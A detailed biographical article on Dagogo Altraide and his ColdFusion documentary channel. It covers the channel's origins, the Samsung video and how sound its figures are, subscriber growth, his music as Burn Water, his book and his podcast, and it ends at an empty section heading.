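# Dagogo Altraide and the ColdFusion documentary channel

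## The early channel: phones, apps and a side project

Dagogo Altraide, an Australian video maker who works in Perth, creates and narrates ColdFusion, a YouTube channel of documentaries about technology, science and business. The channel is unrelated to Adobe's programming platform of the same name. A typical video explains a new technology, or tells how a company such as Samsung or Enron grew or collapsed, over archive footage with no presenter on screen. In October 2026 the channel had 5.3 million subscribers, 588 videos and about 578 million views, according to OutlierKit's *ColdFusion YouTube channel analysis*. In its early years as a technology channel, ColdFusion was a hobby about smartphones, which Altraide kept going alongside an engineering degree, a marketing course and, reportedly, a consulting job.

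### The account and the channel

The only solid date is 3 December 2007, when Altraide registered the YouTube account. vidIQ's *ColdFusion YouTube Channel Stats*, a page of public account data, lists this date. OutlierKit gives the channel's age as 18.9 years, which agrees, but both sites presumably take the date from YouTube, so they count as one piece of evidence.

Profile writers have since treated the registration date as the founding date. According to YesPress' *Dagogo Altraide*, the channel launched in 2007 as a home for phone reviews and app guides. In a fuller account on the profile site YouthMotivator4Life, from about December 2021, Naveen Reddy writes that Altraide first used YouTube in 2007 for music and guitar reviews, for fun, and decided to make technology videos after getting an HTC HD2 smartphone. Reddy dates the start of ColdFusion to 3 December 2007.

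Nobody could have owned an HD2 in 2007, because HTC, a Taiwanese phone maker, announced it in October 2009 and began selling it the following month. The mobile network T-Mobile released it in the United States in March 2010. Techviews' *Top 20 T-Mobile HTC HD2 Apps* (2010) describes it as one of the country's first mainstream Windows Mobile phones with a Snapdragon processor.

YesPress doesn't mention the HD2, so it avoids the contradiction, but "app guides" also fit 2007 badly. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and Google's equivalent for Android followed that October. Phones ran third-party software before then, so a 2007 video about a mobile app is possible, but it would have been an odd subject to build a channel on.

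Altraide himself considers the channel to have started in 2009, two years after the account opened. One of ColdFusion's video descriptions includes the line "independently run by Dagogo Altraide since 2009". The description is undated, but the newest articles in its source list are from September 2022. Unlike 2007, the 2009 date fits the HD2 story.

If both the phone and the year are right, the technology channel began in the last two months of 2009. That date is unreliable, because Altraide was looking back thirteen years and could easily have been a few months out.

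 The HD2 may also have arrived after the first technology videos.

Altraide certainly owned the phone. According to an early description, a short film was "once again" shot on an HD2, with an iPod Touch used for the parts made to look like 8mm film. The iPod Touch had no camera until September 2010, so the film dates from then or later, and "once again" means there was at least one before it. Reddy is the only source for the claim that the HD2 prompted the channel, and none of this proves it.

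Reddy is also the only source for the guitar videos. They would explain the gap between 2007 and 2009, and the early channel did cover more than phones, since another old description links to a music video and a playlist of "more of my art". In *Getting 3 Millions Subscribers on YouTube focusing on Quality*, a 68-minute interview for the podcast State of the Creators, Tawsif Akkas credits Altraide with quality work "over the last decade". The channel had passed 3 million subscribers by then, which dates the interview to about 2021 and the start of that decade to well after 2007. Akkas was speaking loosely in an introduction, but his phrase also suggests that the technology channel began later than the account. The account dates from December 2007 and the technology channel from about 2009, and claims such as YesPress's "18+ years running" count from the account.

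### ColdfusTion

The channel's first known name was ColdfusTion, with a stray capital T. According to YouthMotivator4Life, someone else already had a channel called ColdFusion, and Altraide had earlier used the name for a home-made robot and a school band. Reddy cites no source for either story, though the first would explain the odd spelling.

Few people wrote the channel's name correctly. Technology reporters used "ColdFustion", and Altraide apparently did too in the title of a March 2012 video. The channel's early blog and Facebook page used "coldfustion" in their addresses.

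According to Reddy, Altraide changed the name to ColdFusion TV and later to ColdFusion. There is some support for the middle step, since Tubefilter's *YouTube Millionaires* (2017), an interview with Altraide, uses ColdFusionTV throughout. But a description from about 2018 opens with "welcome to ColdFusion (formerly known as ColdfusTion)" and doesn't mention a period as ColdFusion TV. RokuGuide, a guide to channels on the Roku streaming service, reproduced a channel description with the same line in February 2021. "TV" also remained in the Twitter name @ColdFusion_TV long after the channel had dropped it, so it may have been mainly a way around other people's claims to "ColdFusion".

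### A phone as a computer

The surviving notes from the phone years read like one enthusiast writing to others. Under one video Altraide recommends "a very VERY nice app that I discovered", adds a smiley and links to an Android app called Relaunch. The link goes to Google Play, which Google's app store has been called since March 2012, so the note is no older than that. In another note he offers viewers a "Voxis setup pack" for the HTC One, a phone from 2013, along with wallpapers and a recommended keyboard app. Much of the appeal was visual, since Altraide made Android phones look good and told people how to copy the result.

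"Using The Galaxy Note As A Computer (With Accessories)" was reportedly the first video to take the channel beyond that audience. Reddy dates it to 17 March 2012 and calls it ColdFusion's first viral video, but does not give a view count. The video set out to test whether the Galaxy Note, an oversized Samsung phone with a stylus, could serve as a desktop computer.

More detail survives about the sequel, which Altraide made with the Galaxy Note II, a phone that Samsung released in autumn 2012. PhoneArena's *Video shows how to use the Samsung GALAXY Note II* describes how he connected the phone to a 29-inch monitor with an adapter and an HDMI cable, and controlled it with an Apple wireless keyboard and mouse. In increasingly demanding tests, the phone played two Flash videos at once but began to lag and break down with four running beside two ordinary apps. Most games worked, but one stayed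 stuck in portrait orientation, which looked terrible on a monitor, and another, *Nova 3*, dropped frames.

Altraide also repeated tests from the older phone. Copying and pasting a picture from a web browser had failed on the original Note, which had 1GB of memory, but worked on the Note II, which had 2GB. A television episode played properly from a USB stick on the Note II, while the original Note and the Galaxy S III had both shown contrast problems in dark scenes. PhoneArena's reporter concluded that using the phone as a PC was possible but not really practical, given all the extra equipment. That seems fair, but the comparison is still more useful than a list of specifications because it shows what the extra memory let a person do. It also supports Reddy's account a little, since the results for the original Note must have come from earlier tests.

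PhoneArena had found the video through another phone site, Android Authority, and the story also spread beyond the technology press. The Christian Post's *Galaxy Note 2 Specs Make Device Capable of Functioning Like a PC* reported the same tests and described ColdFustion as a "group". Both outlets call the MHL adapter "HML", so one may well have copied the other, or both may have copied an error in the video's own text. The two articles are therefore weaker evidence of a wide audience than two independent reports would be. They do show that a student's hobby channel could get into the news by late 2012, about five years before it reached a million subscribers.

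### Voxis Launcher

In 2014, according to Reddy, Altraide tried to sell the look of those phones as an app called Voxis Launcher. A launcher replaces an Android phone's home screen and menus, so buyers could have the kind of design they had seen in the videos. Altraide designed the app, and the developer who runs the fitness and technology blog The Bioneer helped write the code and described the release in the blog post *Voxis Launcher*.

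Nearly a thousand people downloaded the $2.99 app on its first day. The developer had released an earlier app alone, "to zero fanfare", and attributed the difference to having a platform, meaning Altraide's viewers. If every download was a sale, the first day brought in just under $3,000 before Google took its 30%. The two partners had to split the rest themselves because Google's system could not pay one app's profits into two accounts.

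The launch also had problems. The partners had tested the app with volunteers, but Android ran on so many devices that bugs got through. Some buyers' phones froze, and on a few the widgets (the small live panels on the home screen) would not load. The developer admitted that this "took a little wind out of the sails and sales". The app's rating was about 3.9 out of 5, and some customers objected to paying $2.99 for what the developer called many months of work. A first update was due within days.

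The partner who wrote this account soon after release hoped to sell more copies, and the account gives no figures beyond the first day. It is still good evidence that by 2014 enough people trusted Altraide's taste to pay for it, and that the channel could launch a product without any advertising.

### Engineering, marketing and the day job

Altraide has said little in public about life outside the channel. YesPress quotes Altraide as saying in a 2020 question-and-answer video, "I'm a pretty private person and don't usually share much about myself." The details of Altraide's education are still fairly reliable. An author biography on Stuff.io, *Author – Dagogo Altraide*, lists mechanical engineering at the University of Western Australia and graduate study in marketing at Curtin University, also in Perth. It gives the channel 1.3 million subscribers, the same figure as in the Tubefilter interview,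 so it probably dates from late 2017.

The dates of Altraide's studies come from profile sites. According to Reddy, Altraide started the engineering degree in 2008, concentrated on materials, and graduated in 2012. YesPress gives the same graduation year and dates the marketing qualification to 2014. If those dates are right, the HD2 came out during the second year of the degree and the Galaxy Note video during the last.

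Altraide's early jobs are less certain. YouthMotivator4Life lists customer service at the supermarket chain Coles from 2008 to 2011, then a post in 2012 as "Vacation Implementation Engineer" at Clough Amec, an oil and gas contractor. YesPress gives the same title and year, and describes the post as a brief engineering career that Altraide left for the channel. In Australia, "vacation" work usually means a student placement between terms, so the post was more likely part of the degree than a profession Altraide gave up. The two profiles may also share a source, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

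According to Reddy, the only source to report this job, Altraide worked from September 2014 to January 2016 as a change management communications consultant for oil and gas clients. Such consultants generally explain new systems and procedures to the staff who have to use them. Altraide disliked the work, was getting encouraging comments on the videos, and left to make them full time. By then, Altraide had also lost interest in phone reviews and turned to the histories of large companies.

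According to the same profile, Altraide became marketing manager for Electro.Aero, an electric aviation company, in May 2016, four months after the consulting ended, and still held the post when Reddy was writing. The job may have taken only a few hours a week, or Reddy may have copied an old entry from an online CV. Either way, the reported end of the consulting job in January 2016 doesn't establish that ColdFusion was Altraide's only work from then on.

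By October 2017 the channel seemed to be Altraide's full-time job. It had a partnership with Studio71, a company that manages online video creators, and Tubefilter mentioned no other job. Altraide told the interviewer that research took about three days for a news video and up to two weeks for a large project such as a company history. When asked whether the schedule was tiring, Altraide said that burnout happened about once every two months and never lasted long.

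## "How BIG is Samsung?" and the move to company history

On 25 April 2015, Altraide uploaded *How BIG is Samsung?*, whose full title adds "They Have a Military Department!" Most of the video is about subjects other than Samsung's phones. It runs for 11 minutes and 23 seconds, which reporters rounded up to 12 minutes, and has had at least 7.9 million views, about eight times the ColdFusion channel's average per video.

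The subject was close to that of the Galaxy Note tests, whose viewers already knew Samsung. Altraide was probably still working as a consultant at the time. The video's description still advertised a ColdfusTion launcher for Android phones.

### Groceries, televisions and artillery

The best outline of the video's opening is *YouTube documentary tries to figure out just how big Samsung really is* (2015), which SamMobile, a news site for Samsung users, published two days after the upload. The video begins with Samsung's founding in 1938 as a grocery trading company. By 1950 Samsung is in insurance, securities and retail, and a decade later it makes its first electronic device, a 12-inch black-and-white television. The video then covers the phones, light bulbs and headphones that viewers might own, and the displays and processors that Samsung sells to companies such as Apple.

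*Just How Big Is Samsung?*, Shaikh's write-up on the technology site Wccftech, has the fullest list of Samsung's stranger businesses. The list includes the K9 Thunder, which Shaikh calls a "full-fledged army tank", and military robots for the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. Samsung also builds ships and skyscrapers, runs theme parks and gives $100 million a year to medical research. Shaikh reports feeling "overwhelmed and a little worried".

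The video takes a brand that viewers think they know, goes back to when it was a firm with 40 employees, and adds industries until the brand looks unfamiliar. This approach works well, but Altraide did not invent it. Sackmann and Trousil (2013) had opened *Samsung*, an article for the Czech computer magazine *Chip*, by asking readers what the Burj Khalifa, the K9 Thunder and the iPhone have in common. The hardware site KitGuru recommended a video by CNET, a technology news outlet, that covered much of the same material.

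The write-ups were friendly and mostly retold the video. Besides those on SamMobile and Wccftech, there was a Brazilian one on Showmetech, *On top of the world*, in which Abdala called the story impressive and listed some of the numbers. None of these writers disputed a figure. The closest thing to a check was *How BIG is Samsung?*, a thread on the AnandTech hardware forum in which Achtung! recommended the video and said that it was "going viral".

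TIME may also have featured the Samsung video. *Dagogo Altraide*, an author biography on the publisher Open Road Media's website, includes the line "His work has been featured on Time.com" but gives no date or video title. The YouthMotivator4Life profile instead mentions a feature in Time Magazine about the Samsung video, and the YesPress profile also refers to "Time magazine", but neither gives a headline or date. Authors usually supply their own publisher biographies, so the claim of a TIME feature probably comes from Altraide himself, and only Reddy connects it with the Samsung video.

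### Checking the figures

Abdala cites ColdFusion as the article's source, so the figures probably come from the video, though Abdala may have added some. The most striking figure is that Samsung makes up 17% of South Korea's GDP.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value that producers in a country add in a year, or their sales minus what they buy from other firms. Suppose Samsung sells a phone for $500 and buys $300 worth of parts from outside suppliers. Its revenue includes the full $500, but it has added only $200 of value, and part of that belongs in Vietnam's GDP if a factory there assembled the phone. Dividing a company's revenue by a country's GDP therefore compares the sizes of the two numbers but doesn't give the company's share of the economy. The ratio could exceed 100% for a big enough trading firm in a small enough country.

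Achtung! made essentially this objection when another forum member put Samsung at about a quarter of the economy. The post divides Samsung's 2014 revenue of $305 billion by a GDP of about $1.5 trillion and gets 23%, but the correct answer is 20%, because $305 billion was miswritten as $0.35 trillion. Achtung! guessed that the real contribution was 5% at most, without giving a calculation.

The 17% doesn't match the rest of Abdala's list either. Revenue of $305 billion would be 17% of a GDP of about $1.8 trillion, well above the forum's figure. The 17% probably comes from an earlier year. A fair statement for 2014 would have been that Samsung's sales were equal to about a fifth of South Korea's GDP, not that Samsung was "17% of Korea's total GDP". Professional journalists made the same mistake. The other forum member replied with passages from The Atlantic and The Independent that both put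 Samsung at a fifth of the economy. Abdala also writes that Samsung would be the 35th richest country, which again compares revenue with GDP.

The comparison between Samsung's $305 billion and Apple's $183 billion has a similar problem. The larger number covers the whole Samsung group, about 80 legally separate businesses that include insurers and a shipbuilder. Achtung! concluded that Samsung was bigger than Apple, Toyota and Volkswagen. But *5 Surprising Things You Didn’t Know About Samsung—But Should* (Pressman, 2016), in Fortune, reports that Samsung placed 13th on that year's Global 500, which ranks companies by revenue and counts only Samsung Electronics, not the rest of the group. Apple, Toyota and Volkswagen all ranked higher.

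Some of the other numbers are better supported. Abdala gives research spending of $14 billion for 2014, and the Android site nextpit gives more than $14 billion for 2015. The claim that Samsung has been the largest maker of memory chips "since 1983" is about ten years too early, because Samsung only committed to the business around 1983. SamMobile's outline also dates the television too early, because Samsung did not found its electronics company until 1969. That may be SamMobile's error, as Shaikh dates Samsung's entry into electronics to the 1960s.

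The "military department" in the title was real. Samsung Techwin, a subsidiary, made the K9 Thunder, which Sackmann and Trousil correctly call a self-propelled howitzer. Unlike a tank, which fights targets its crew can see, a howitzer shells targets many kilometres away. Samsung had agreed in November 2014 to sell Techwin to Hanwha, another Korean group, and the sale closed about two months after Altraide's upload. Samsung was also the main member of the consortium that built the Burj Khalifa, so "Samsung built the world's tallest building" is a reasonable simplification.

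Altraide's seven listed sources help explain the mixture: Wikipedia, an academic article, a Samsung report, a site that offers student essays, and three lists of surprising facts. People who write such lists copy from each other and tend to drop any qualifications attached to the original figures. Samsung did work in every industry the video covers, and the broad story isn't invented or careless. The video is weakest where it uses numbers to show scale, which matters because its subject is Samsung's size.

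### Five seconds a scene

Two and a half years later, in the October 2017 interview with Tubefilter, Altraide said that the "How Big Is" series and stories about the rise and fall of a company needed up to two weeks of research, compared with three days for a news video. The series had grown out of the Samsung format.

The research stage is mostly cutting. Altraide described taking in information and asking, "Okay what are they ACTUALLY saying?" The answer might be a plain version of some technical jargon, or an analogy. Asking this would have exposed the problem with the GDP figure, since those sources had only compared two large numbers and found that one was about a fifth of the other.

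Altraide's rule of thumb was that no scene should last more than five seconds. Someone watching with the sound off should still have a rough idea of the subject. Altraide tended to fade between concepts to keep the quick changes from becoming overwhelming.

This is a lot of work. At five seconds a scene, a video as long as the Samsung one needs at least 137 scenes, and each has to show something relevant. The video's description credits the animations to a separate website, hellosavants.com, so Altraide had outside help with some scenes even in 2015. The rule also suits some subjects better than others. Viewers can take in a shipyard or a skyscraper in five seconds, but the difference between revenue and value added takes longer to explain, although a narrator can keep talking over several scenes.

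Altraide also told Tubefilter that constructive comments from viewers could change later videos, including their technical content and phrasing. There is some evidence of this in the video descriptions. The description of a history of Sony includes a note headed "Some corrections", which credits Philips as Sony's partner in creating the CD and fixes a slip of the tongue about the PlayStation. Viewers who don't open the description will miss the note, but many video makers would not have corrected the errors at all.

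The sources also improved. For the Sony video, Altraide used Sony's own corporate history, Wikipedia and a television documentary. His history of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, from about 2018, has eleven sources, including an annual report, a Bloomberg interview with the founder, Masayoshi Son, and a biography of Son. An annual report is a much better source for revenue figures than a list of nine amazing facts. But a company's own history is hardly neutral, and three descriptions are a small sample.

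### More companies, and a spacecraft

The series later covered Apple and other companies. ColdFusion's *How BIG is Apple?* begins, according to its description, with Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak dressed as *Alice in Wonderland* characters at a shopping mall for $3 an hour. Like Samsung's start as a 40-employee grocery firm, this small, slightly comic beginning makes the company's later size more impressive. The description dates the scene to 1969, which looks too early, since Jobs was 14 for most of that year and the two are usually said to have met around 1971.

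By February 2021, when RokuGuide listed the channel's categories, "How Big" also covered Tesla, Facebook and Amazon. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, had its own category. A "How Big" video can succeed as a list of surprising holdings in roughly the right order, but a video about a collapse has to explain what caused it.

Altraide eventually returned to Samsung in ColdFusion's *Samsung is in Crisis*, released on 23 November 2024. The video begins with a stock panic that had wiped out $122 billion. It runs for 17 minutes and 28 seconds, one and a half times as long as the 2015 video, and its credits list five people, including Altraide. By October 2026 it had 3.5 million views, a little under half the older video's total.

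The channel's most-viewed video, *Three Men Lost in Space*, is about a space mission rather than a company. It tells the story of Apollo 13, the 1970 Moon mission whose crew had to get home after an oxygen tank exploded. Altraide published it on 27 February 2021, and OutlierKit lists it at 17.0 million views, about 3% of the channel's total. The video is 23 and a half minutes long, and Altraide is the only person in the credits. Its source list consisted only of the words "coming soon", which were apparently still there in June 2025.

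### Subscribers and running time

The channel had more than 1.3 million subscribers at the time of the Tubefilter interview. Altraide compared that number to the population of Perth, citing a figure of 1.6 million for the city. Nine years later, the channel had about four times as many subscribers. One of the later counts comes from CreatorDB's *ColdFusion* (2026), a page of statistics for advertisers.

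| Date | Subscribers | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2017 | over 1.3 million | Tubefilter |
| December 2021 | over 3 million | YouthMotivator4Life |
| January 2023 | 4 million | YesPress |
| July 2025 | 5.06 million | vidIQ |
| July 2026 | 5.22 million | CreatorDB |
| October 2026 | 5.3 million | OutlierKit |

Over the whole nine years the average gain is about 0.44 million a year. If YesPress has the right month for the 4 million mark, the channel gained about 0.51 million a year up to January 2023 and about 0.42 million a year from then until July 2025. Since July 2025 the rate has been about 0.19 million a year. Even that may be generous, because OutlierKit gives 5.25 million elsewhere on the same page, which would make it 0.15 million. (CreatorDB reports a gain of only 30,000 for the year to July 2026, but its own chart climbs from about 5 million to 5.2 million, so that figure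 is probably a mistake.)

ColdFusion is therefore still growing, but at less than half its average pace. The subscriber totals exclude people who have unsubscribed, so they can't show whether fewer viewers are joining or more are leaving.

Views have held up better. The channel gained about 48.7 million views between the vidIQ and OutlierKit counts, or roughly 107,000 a day, compared with a lifetime average of 84,000. That average is easy to beat because it includes the years when hardly anyone was watching. Still, there is no sign here that the audience is leaving, and most people who like this sort of video may simply have subscribed already.

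Those viewers now get longer videos. The average recent upload is 19 minutes and 25 seconds long according to OutlierKit, and was 19.5 minutes according to vidIQ in July 2025. A copy of Altraide's channel page from about January 2025 shows seven videos that average 21 minutes, and even the shortest, at 13:34, is longer than the Samsung documentary. "From 12 minutes to 19" is a rough comparison, because the 2015 figure comes from only one video. The change came well before the recent slowdown in subscribers, since the Apollo 13 video from early 2021 was already longer than today's average.

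## The book, the music and the podcast

Altraide has written a good deal of ColdFusion's music himself. The music is the oldest of his three side projects. The others are a book on the history of technology, published in January 2019, and a podcast about technology news that ran until July 2024.

### Burn Water

Altraide releases music as Burn Water. The earliest firm date for the name is 1 April 2013, when Simon's *Burn Water* (2013), on the music site Indie Shuffle, recommended one of Altraide's tracks for a lazy afternoon. The track repeats a twisted sample of Alicia Keys' "No One" over layered synthesizers and heavy bass. Simon heard smooth R&B in it, while Altraide called it "post-trap". Trap is a style of hip-hop with deep bass and fast hi-hats, so Altraide probably meant something slower and softer that kept the bass. A short biography on the same page, taken from the listening site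 Last.fm, names Altraide as the producer and mentions guitars as well as beats.

YesPress dates the start of Burn Water to 2013. That may be right, but a track had reached a music blog by the start of April that year, so Altraide could easily have begun earlier. YesPress is also the only source for the claim that the name comes from a throwaway line in the American television comedy *Arrested Development*, and it doesn't quote the line or identify the episode.

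Burn Water is clearly Altraide's stage name. ColdFusion's video descriptions link to Burn Water's Bandcamp and SoundCloud pages as "My music" or "Music I produce", and one soundtrack list credits "Burn Water (ColdFusion)". Akkas also uses the name for him in the notes to the State of the Creators interview.

The channel promoted other people's music too. When it reached 50,000 subscribers, Altraide made a long mix of songs by artists from earlier videos, with time codes so viewers could look up songs they liked. According to Summify's *The Visual Chill Mix Vol.1 [Help Give Underground Artists Exposure]*, a machine-written summary that is only a rough guide, the mix included a Burn Water track and invited musicians to submit work for the next one. The word "underground" was used loosely, since the mix also had remixes of M.I.A. and Sky Ferreira by less famous artists. RokuGuide still listed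 music mixes by unsigned artists as one of the channel's categories in February 2021.

### From the closing track to most of the soundtrack

Soundtrack credits are the best record of what Altraide was making and when. The table covers nine videos from ColdFusion's audio feed on Apple Podcasts, which republishes old videos without their upload dates. For most of them, the table therefore gives the date of the newest article in the video's source list, and the video itself may be a little later.

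| Approximate date | Video | Burn Water credits | Titles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 or later | *Robots Learn to Say "No"* | 1 of 6 | "Sonder" |
| 2016 | *The Chronicles of SpaceX* | 2 of 9 | "Melbourne", twice |
| Before mid-January 2019 | *The Odd Journey of the Mp3 Player* | 1 of 11 | "Never Lose Sight" |
| After mid-September 2021 | *The Chronicle of Spotify* | 1 of 9 | "Power" |
| June 2022 | *Did Google's A.I. Just Become Sentient?* | 0 of 7 | none |
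| November 2022 | *Why Meta Crashed 70%* | 1 of 6 | "Take Flight" |
| November 2022 | *FTX Disaster* | 2 of 9 | "Nostalgia Dreams" (Deep Mix), "Being Honest" |
| December 2022 | *It's Time to Regard A.I.* | 7 of 13 | "Ikigai", "Yesterday's Future", "Passage of Time" and four more |
| January 2023 | *Elon's Twitter Chaos* | 7 of 9 | "May You Have a Nice Future", "Eunoia", two unreleased tracks and three more |

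For years Altraide mostly used Burn Water tracks to end his videos. "Sonder", "Never Lose Sight", "Power" and "Take Flight" each come last in their video's track list, and the description of a video about Windows Phone credits "Ikigai" as the outro. Around the end of 2022, Burn Water went from one or two tracks per video to more than half the soundtrack. This is based on a small sample of nine videos out of nearly 600, and a different nine might show a less sudden change.

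Altraide doesn't explain the change in these notes. One likely reason is money. A record company can often claim the advertising income from a YouTube video that uses its song, and a producer who owns the music avoids that. Money can't be the whole explanation, since the December 2022 video also used music by Aphex Twin and Tangerine Dream, two of the best-known electronic acts.

That video also used "Take Flight (Instrumental)". The label implies that another version has vocals, which would distract from the narration. Altraide seems to have written at least some of this music as songs, then adapted it for the documentaries.

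Some of the music appeared in videos before it went on sale. ColdFusion's credits for the Twitter video include "Track 4" and "Track 5", both marked "Unreleased". The link beside "Track 5" also appears under a video about the James Webb Space Telescope, where it is listed for the closing track.

### *Angel*

The 2021 album *Angel* shows the same habit over a longer period. Album Blitz's *Burn Water*, a track listing on a music database, has eight tracks totalling 26 minutes and 39 seconds. "Call to Earth" is the longest at 4:38, "Interlude" is the shortest at 2:12, and the title track comes last. Altraide's name isn't in the listing, but the fifth track is "Never Lose Sight", which is credited to Burn Water in the MP3-player video, released while Altraide's book was still on preorder. The track was therefore at least about two years old when the album came out.

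YesPress calls Burn Water's music "ambient and atmospheric", whereas Simon describes it as R&B with a lot of bass. *Angel* may fall between the two. Its tracks average three minutes and 20 seconds, which is normal for a pop song and short for ambient music, but running times are weak evidence of style.

Altraide kept releasing, or at least finishing, music after *Angel*. ColdFusion's description of the Spotify video opens with a link to "My New Album" on Bandcamp. The newest article in the description's source list is from 17 September 2021, so the album could be *Angel* or a later one. "Power", the Burn Water track in the video, isn't on *Angel*, and neither are any of the titles from late 2022 and January 2023. Some of those tracks may be older than the credits suggest, as "Never Lose Sight" was.

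### *New Thinking*

Altraide's book is *ColdFusion Presents: New Thinking*, with a subtitle that begins "From Einstein to Artificial Intelligence". A trade listing, Turner Publishing's *ColdFusion Presents* (2019), dates the 280-page hardcover to 15 January 2019. YesPress gives 2018, perhaps because Altraide was already taking preorders under his videos by then. The listing is better evidence because it refers to a particular edition, and the preorder link under the MP3-player video has the same ISBN.

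The book starts well before Einstein. A customer review on Desertcart's shop page *ColdFusion Presents* describes a concise chronology from the Industrial Revolution through the information age to quantum computing and machine learning, ending with Altraide's speculation about the future of technology, including its morality and its effects on daily life. Artificial intelligence therefore appears twice, as current research and as part of the speculation. The book covers more than two centuries in 280 pages, so no subject can get very much room.

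According to the same reviewer, the book's central premise is that people advance by building on the work of great predecessors, and that occasionally a pioneer produces something without precedent. The blurb for Altraide's *ColdFusion Presents* also says the book covers the "driving forces and motivations" of inventors, and recommends it to readers of *The Innovators*, Walter Isaacson's history of the people who built computers and the internet. This approach is close to that of the company videos, but it focuses on a person rather than a firm.

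The MP3-player video, from the months before publication, is a good example of this method. Its description traces the device to Kane Kramer in 1979 rather than to Apple's iPod in 2001. A forgotten inventor and a surprising date make a better story than a list of components. But strictly speaking, Kramer's idea could not have been an MP3 player, because engineers only settled the MP3 format in the early 1990s. Anyone who tells history through pioneers has to decide whose contribution counts as the invention, and the earliest person with the idea is often the most appealing choice. The two halves of the book's premise are also slightly at odds, because inventors who build on other people's work seldom produce something without precedent.

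The blurb is probably less careful than the book. It credits "audacious thinkers" with having "propelled us into the age of superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means a machine that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, and no such machine existed in 2019. Publishers often write blurbs without much help from the author, so the phrase is poor evidence of what Altraide thought about AI.

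ColdFusion's video descriptions advertise the book as the "9th best technology history book" according to BookAuthority, a recommendation website that ranks books with a formula based on signals such as ratings and public recommendations. No panel of judges reads the entries, so a place on a list is not a prize, and the order can change as the data does. The claim is modest enough to be believable, and mostly means that the book sold to people who liked it. YesPress changes it to "Top Ten Technology Books of All Time", which drops the word "history" and so moves the book from a fairly narrow category to a much broader one that includes programming manuals and engineering textbooks.

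### *Through The Web*

Altraide has two podcasts. *ColdFusion* is the audio feed of the videos. On *Through The Web*, Altraide and Akkas discussed the week's technology news, usually for 40 minutes to an hour. The show appeared under the ColdFusion Collective brand and has 83 listed episodes. A typical 2023 episode covered four or five stories, with personal updates and sometimes a "comment of the week". Brayden, the show's producer, joined as a third host in July 2023.

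YesPress wrongly dates the podcast's launch to 2024. An index of the show under the names of Altraide and Akkas lists 82 episodes, 62 of them older than the one from 18 July 2023. At one episode a week, the show would have started in about May 2022. That estimate fits with the description of ColdFusion's June 2022 video about Google, which already links to a podcast, and with a December 2023 episode in which the hosts reviewed predictions they had made a year earlier. YesPress also describes the podcast in 2026 as active and regularly updated, although its last listed episode was two years old.

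The podcast's guests came mostly from technology companies and YouTube. Kaiwei Tang, a co-founder of the minimalist phone maker Light, discussed why people were giving up smartphones, a trend Altraide also covered in a ColdFusion video. Carl Pei, the chief executive of the phone company Nothing, appeared in September 2023. Later guests included Coffeezilla, who investigates online scams, and the airline pilot behind the channel Mentour Pilot, who talked about Boeing.

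AI was the show's most regular subject. About half of the last 24 episodes have AI, an AI product or an AI company in the title, and one from September 2023 lists "AI Fatigue" among its topics. Altraide had already addressed whether an AI can think and feel, in the description of the June 2022 video about Google engineers who thought one of the company's chatbots might be sentient. Altraide wrote, "The answer is no", and added that the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, seemed to have been passed. Both statements could be true, because a machine could talk like a person without feeling anything. But scientists have no agreed test for whether something has feelings, so the "no" is more confident than the evidence allows.

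Altraide's video about ChatGPT, from around December 2022, drew on two recorded interviews with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. About six months later, Altraide met Altman in person. The episode that followed, from around the end of June 2023, opens with a chapter called "Dagogo met Sam Altman!", which takes up almost nine of its 67 minutes. The hosts then discuss the OceanGate submarine and Mark Zuckerberg's proposed fight with Elon Musk.

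By early 2024 the weekly schedule had broken down. Altraide and Akkas returned on 20 February with the note "We are back - but only for a bit" and a first chapter on the podcast's future. Nearly all the rest of the episode, titled "OpenAI's Sora Changes Everything", was about OpenAI's video generator. The chapters cover whether Sora would replace existing video tools, why some people weren't impressed, and how it compares with Runway, a rival generator. OpenAI had announced Sora only five days earlier and had not yet opened it to the public, so the hosts were presumably judging it by clips that OpenAI had chosen to publish, which would tend to favour Sora in the comparison.

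The April 2024 episode of Through The Web, *Why AI Can Never Replace Musicians feat. Rick Beato*, came closest to Altraide's own work. In the 49-minute interview, Beato, an American producer who explains music on YouTube, discusses his creative process and childhood influences, what makes a good song, and what AI means for the future of musicians.

"Never" is a strong word for the title, and the timing was awkward because Udio, a service that turns a written request into a finished song, had opened to the public earlier the same month. The claim is easiest to defend for musicians whom people follow as individuals, since a fan of a particular songwriter isn't looking for a substitute. It is much harder to defend for background music. Someone watching a documentary about Twitter hasn't chosen the soundtrack and may barely notice it, so a producer who needs nine tracks for a video could generate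 them cheaply. Altraide was unusually well placed to see both sides, because he had an album to sell and also needed hours of music a year for his videos.

Only one more episode followed, in which Louis Rossmann, a repair technician and campaigner, discussed why companies make their devices hard to fix. ColdFusion's viewers had long been asking for the subject, so Altraide also covered it in a video on the main channel. The show released five episodes between 20 February and 16 July 2024, according to dates listed for Altraide and Akkas.

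## Writing and narrating ColdFusion in 2025 and 2026

After *Through The Web* stopped in July 2024, Altraide and Akkas kept working together on ColdFusion's documentaries. In 2025 and 2026 the channel released about three a month. Roughly a third were about AI, and most of those covered something going wrong with it.

### Who makes the videos

"I create and narrate all the videos on here," Altraide writes in the channel description, which vidIQ reproduces. CreatorDB goes much further, saying that he writes, narrates and produces everything and runs the channel "entirely on his own". But Altraide could say he creates the videos even if others help him make them.

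The credits contradict CreatorDB. A video about AI-made junk on YouTube, from around the start of June 2026, has the line "Created by: Dagogo Altraide" and lists Akkas and Altraide as producers, according to the video description reproduced in digifella's *YouTube’s 20% AI Slop* (2026). An older video about robots, from September 2024 at the latest, has more detailed credits. The copy on Wizdeo, a YouTube statistics site, lists Altraide as the only producer, Altraide and Akkas as the writers, and Tanzim Uddin and Altraide as the editors. The Samsung video of November 2024 had five names in its credits.

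Altraide therefore has at least one regular colleague and has shared the writing and editing on some videos. The June 2026 credits don't list a writer or an editor, so it is unclear who wrote that script. None of these credits lists another narrator. CreatorDB's description would have been more accurate in 2021, when the Apollo 13 video credited only Altraide.

Altraide narrates the videos under his own name and presumably agrees with them, but a sentence quoted as his opinion may be one that Akkas wrote.

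### Three videos a month

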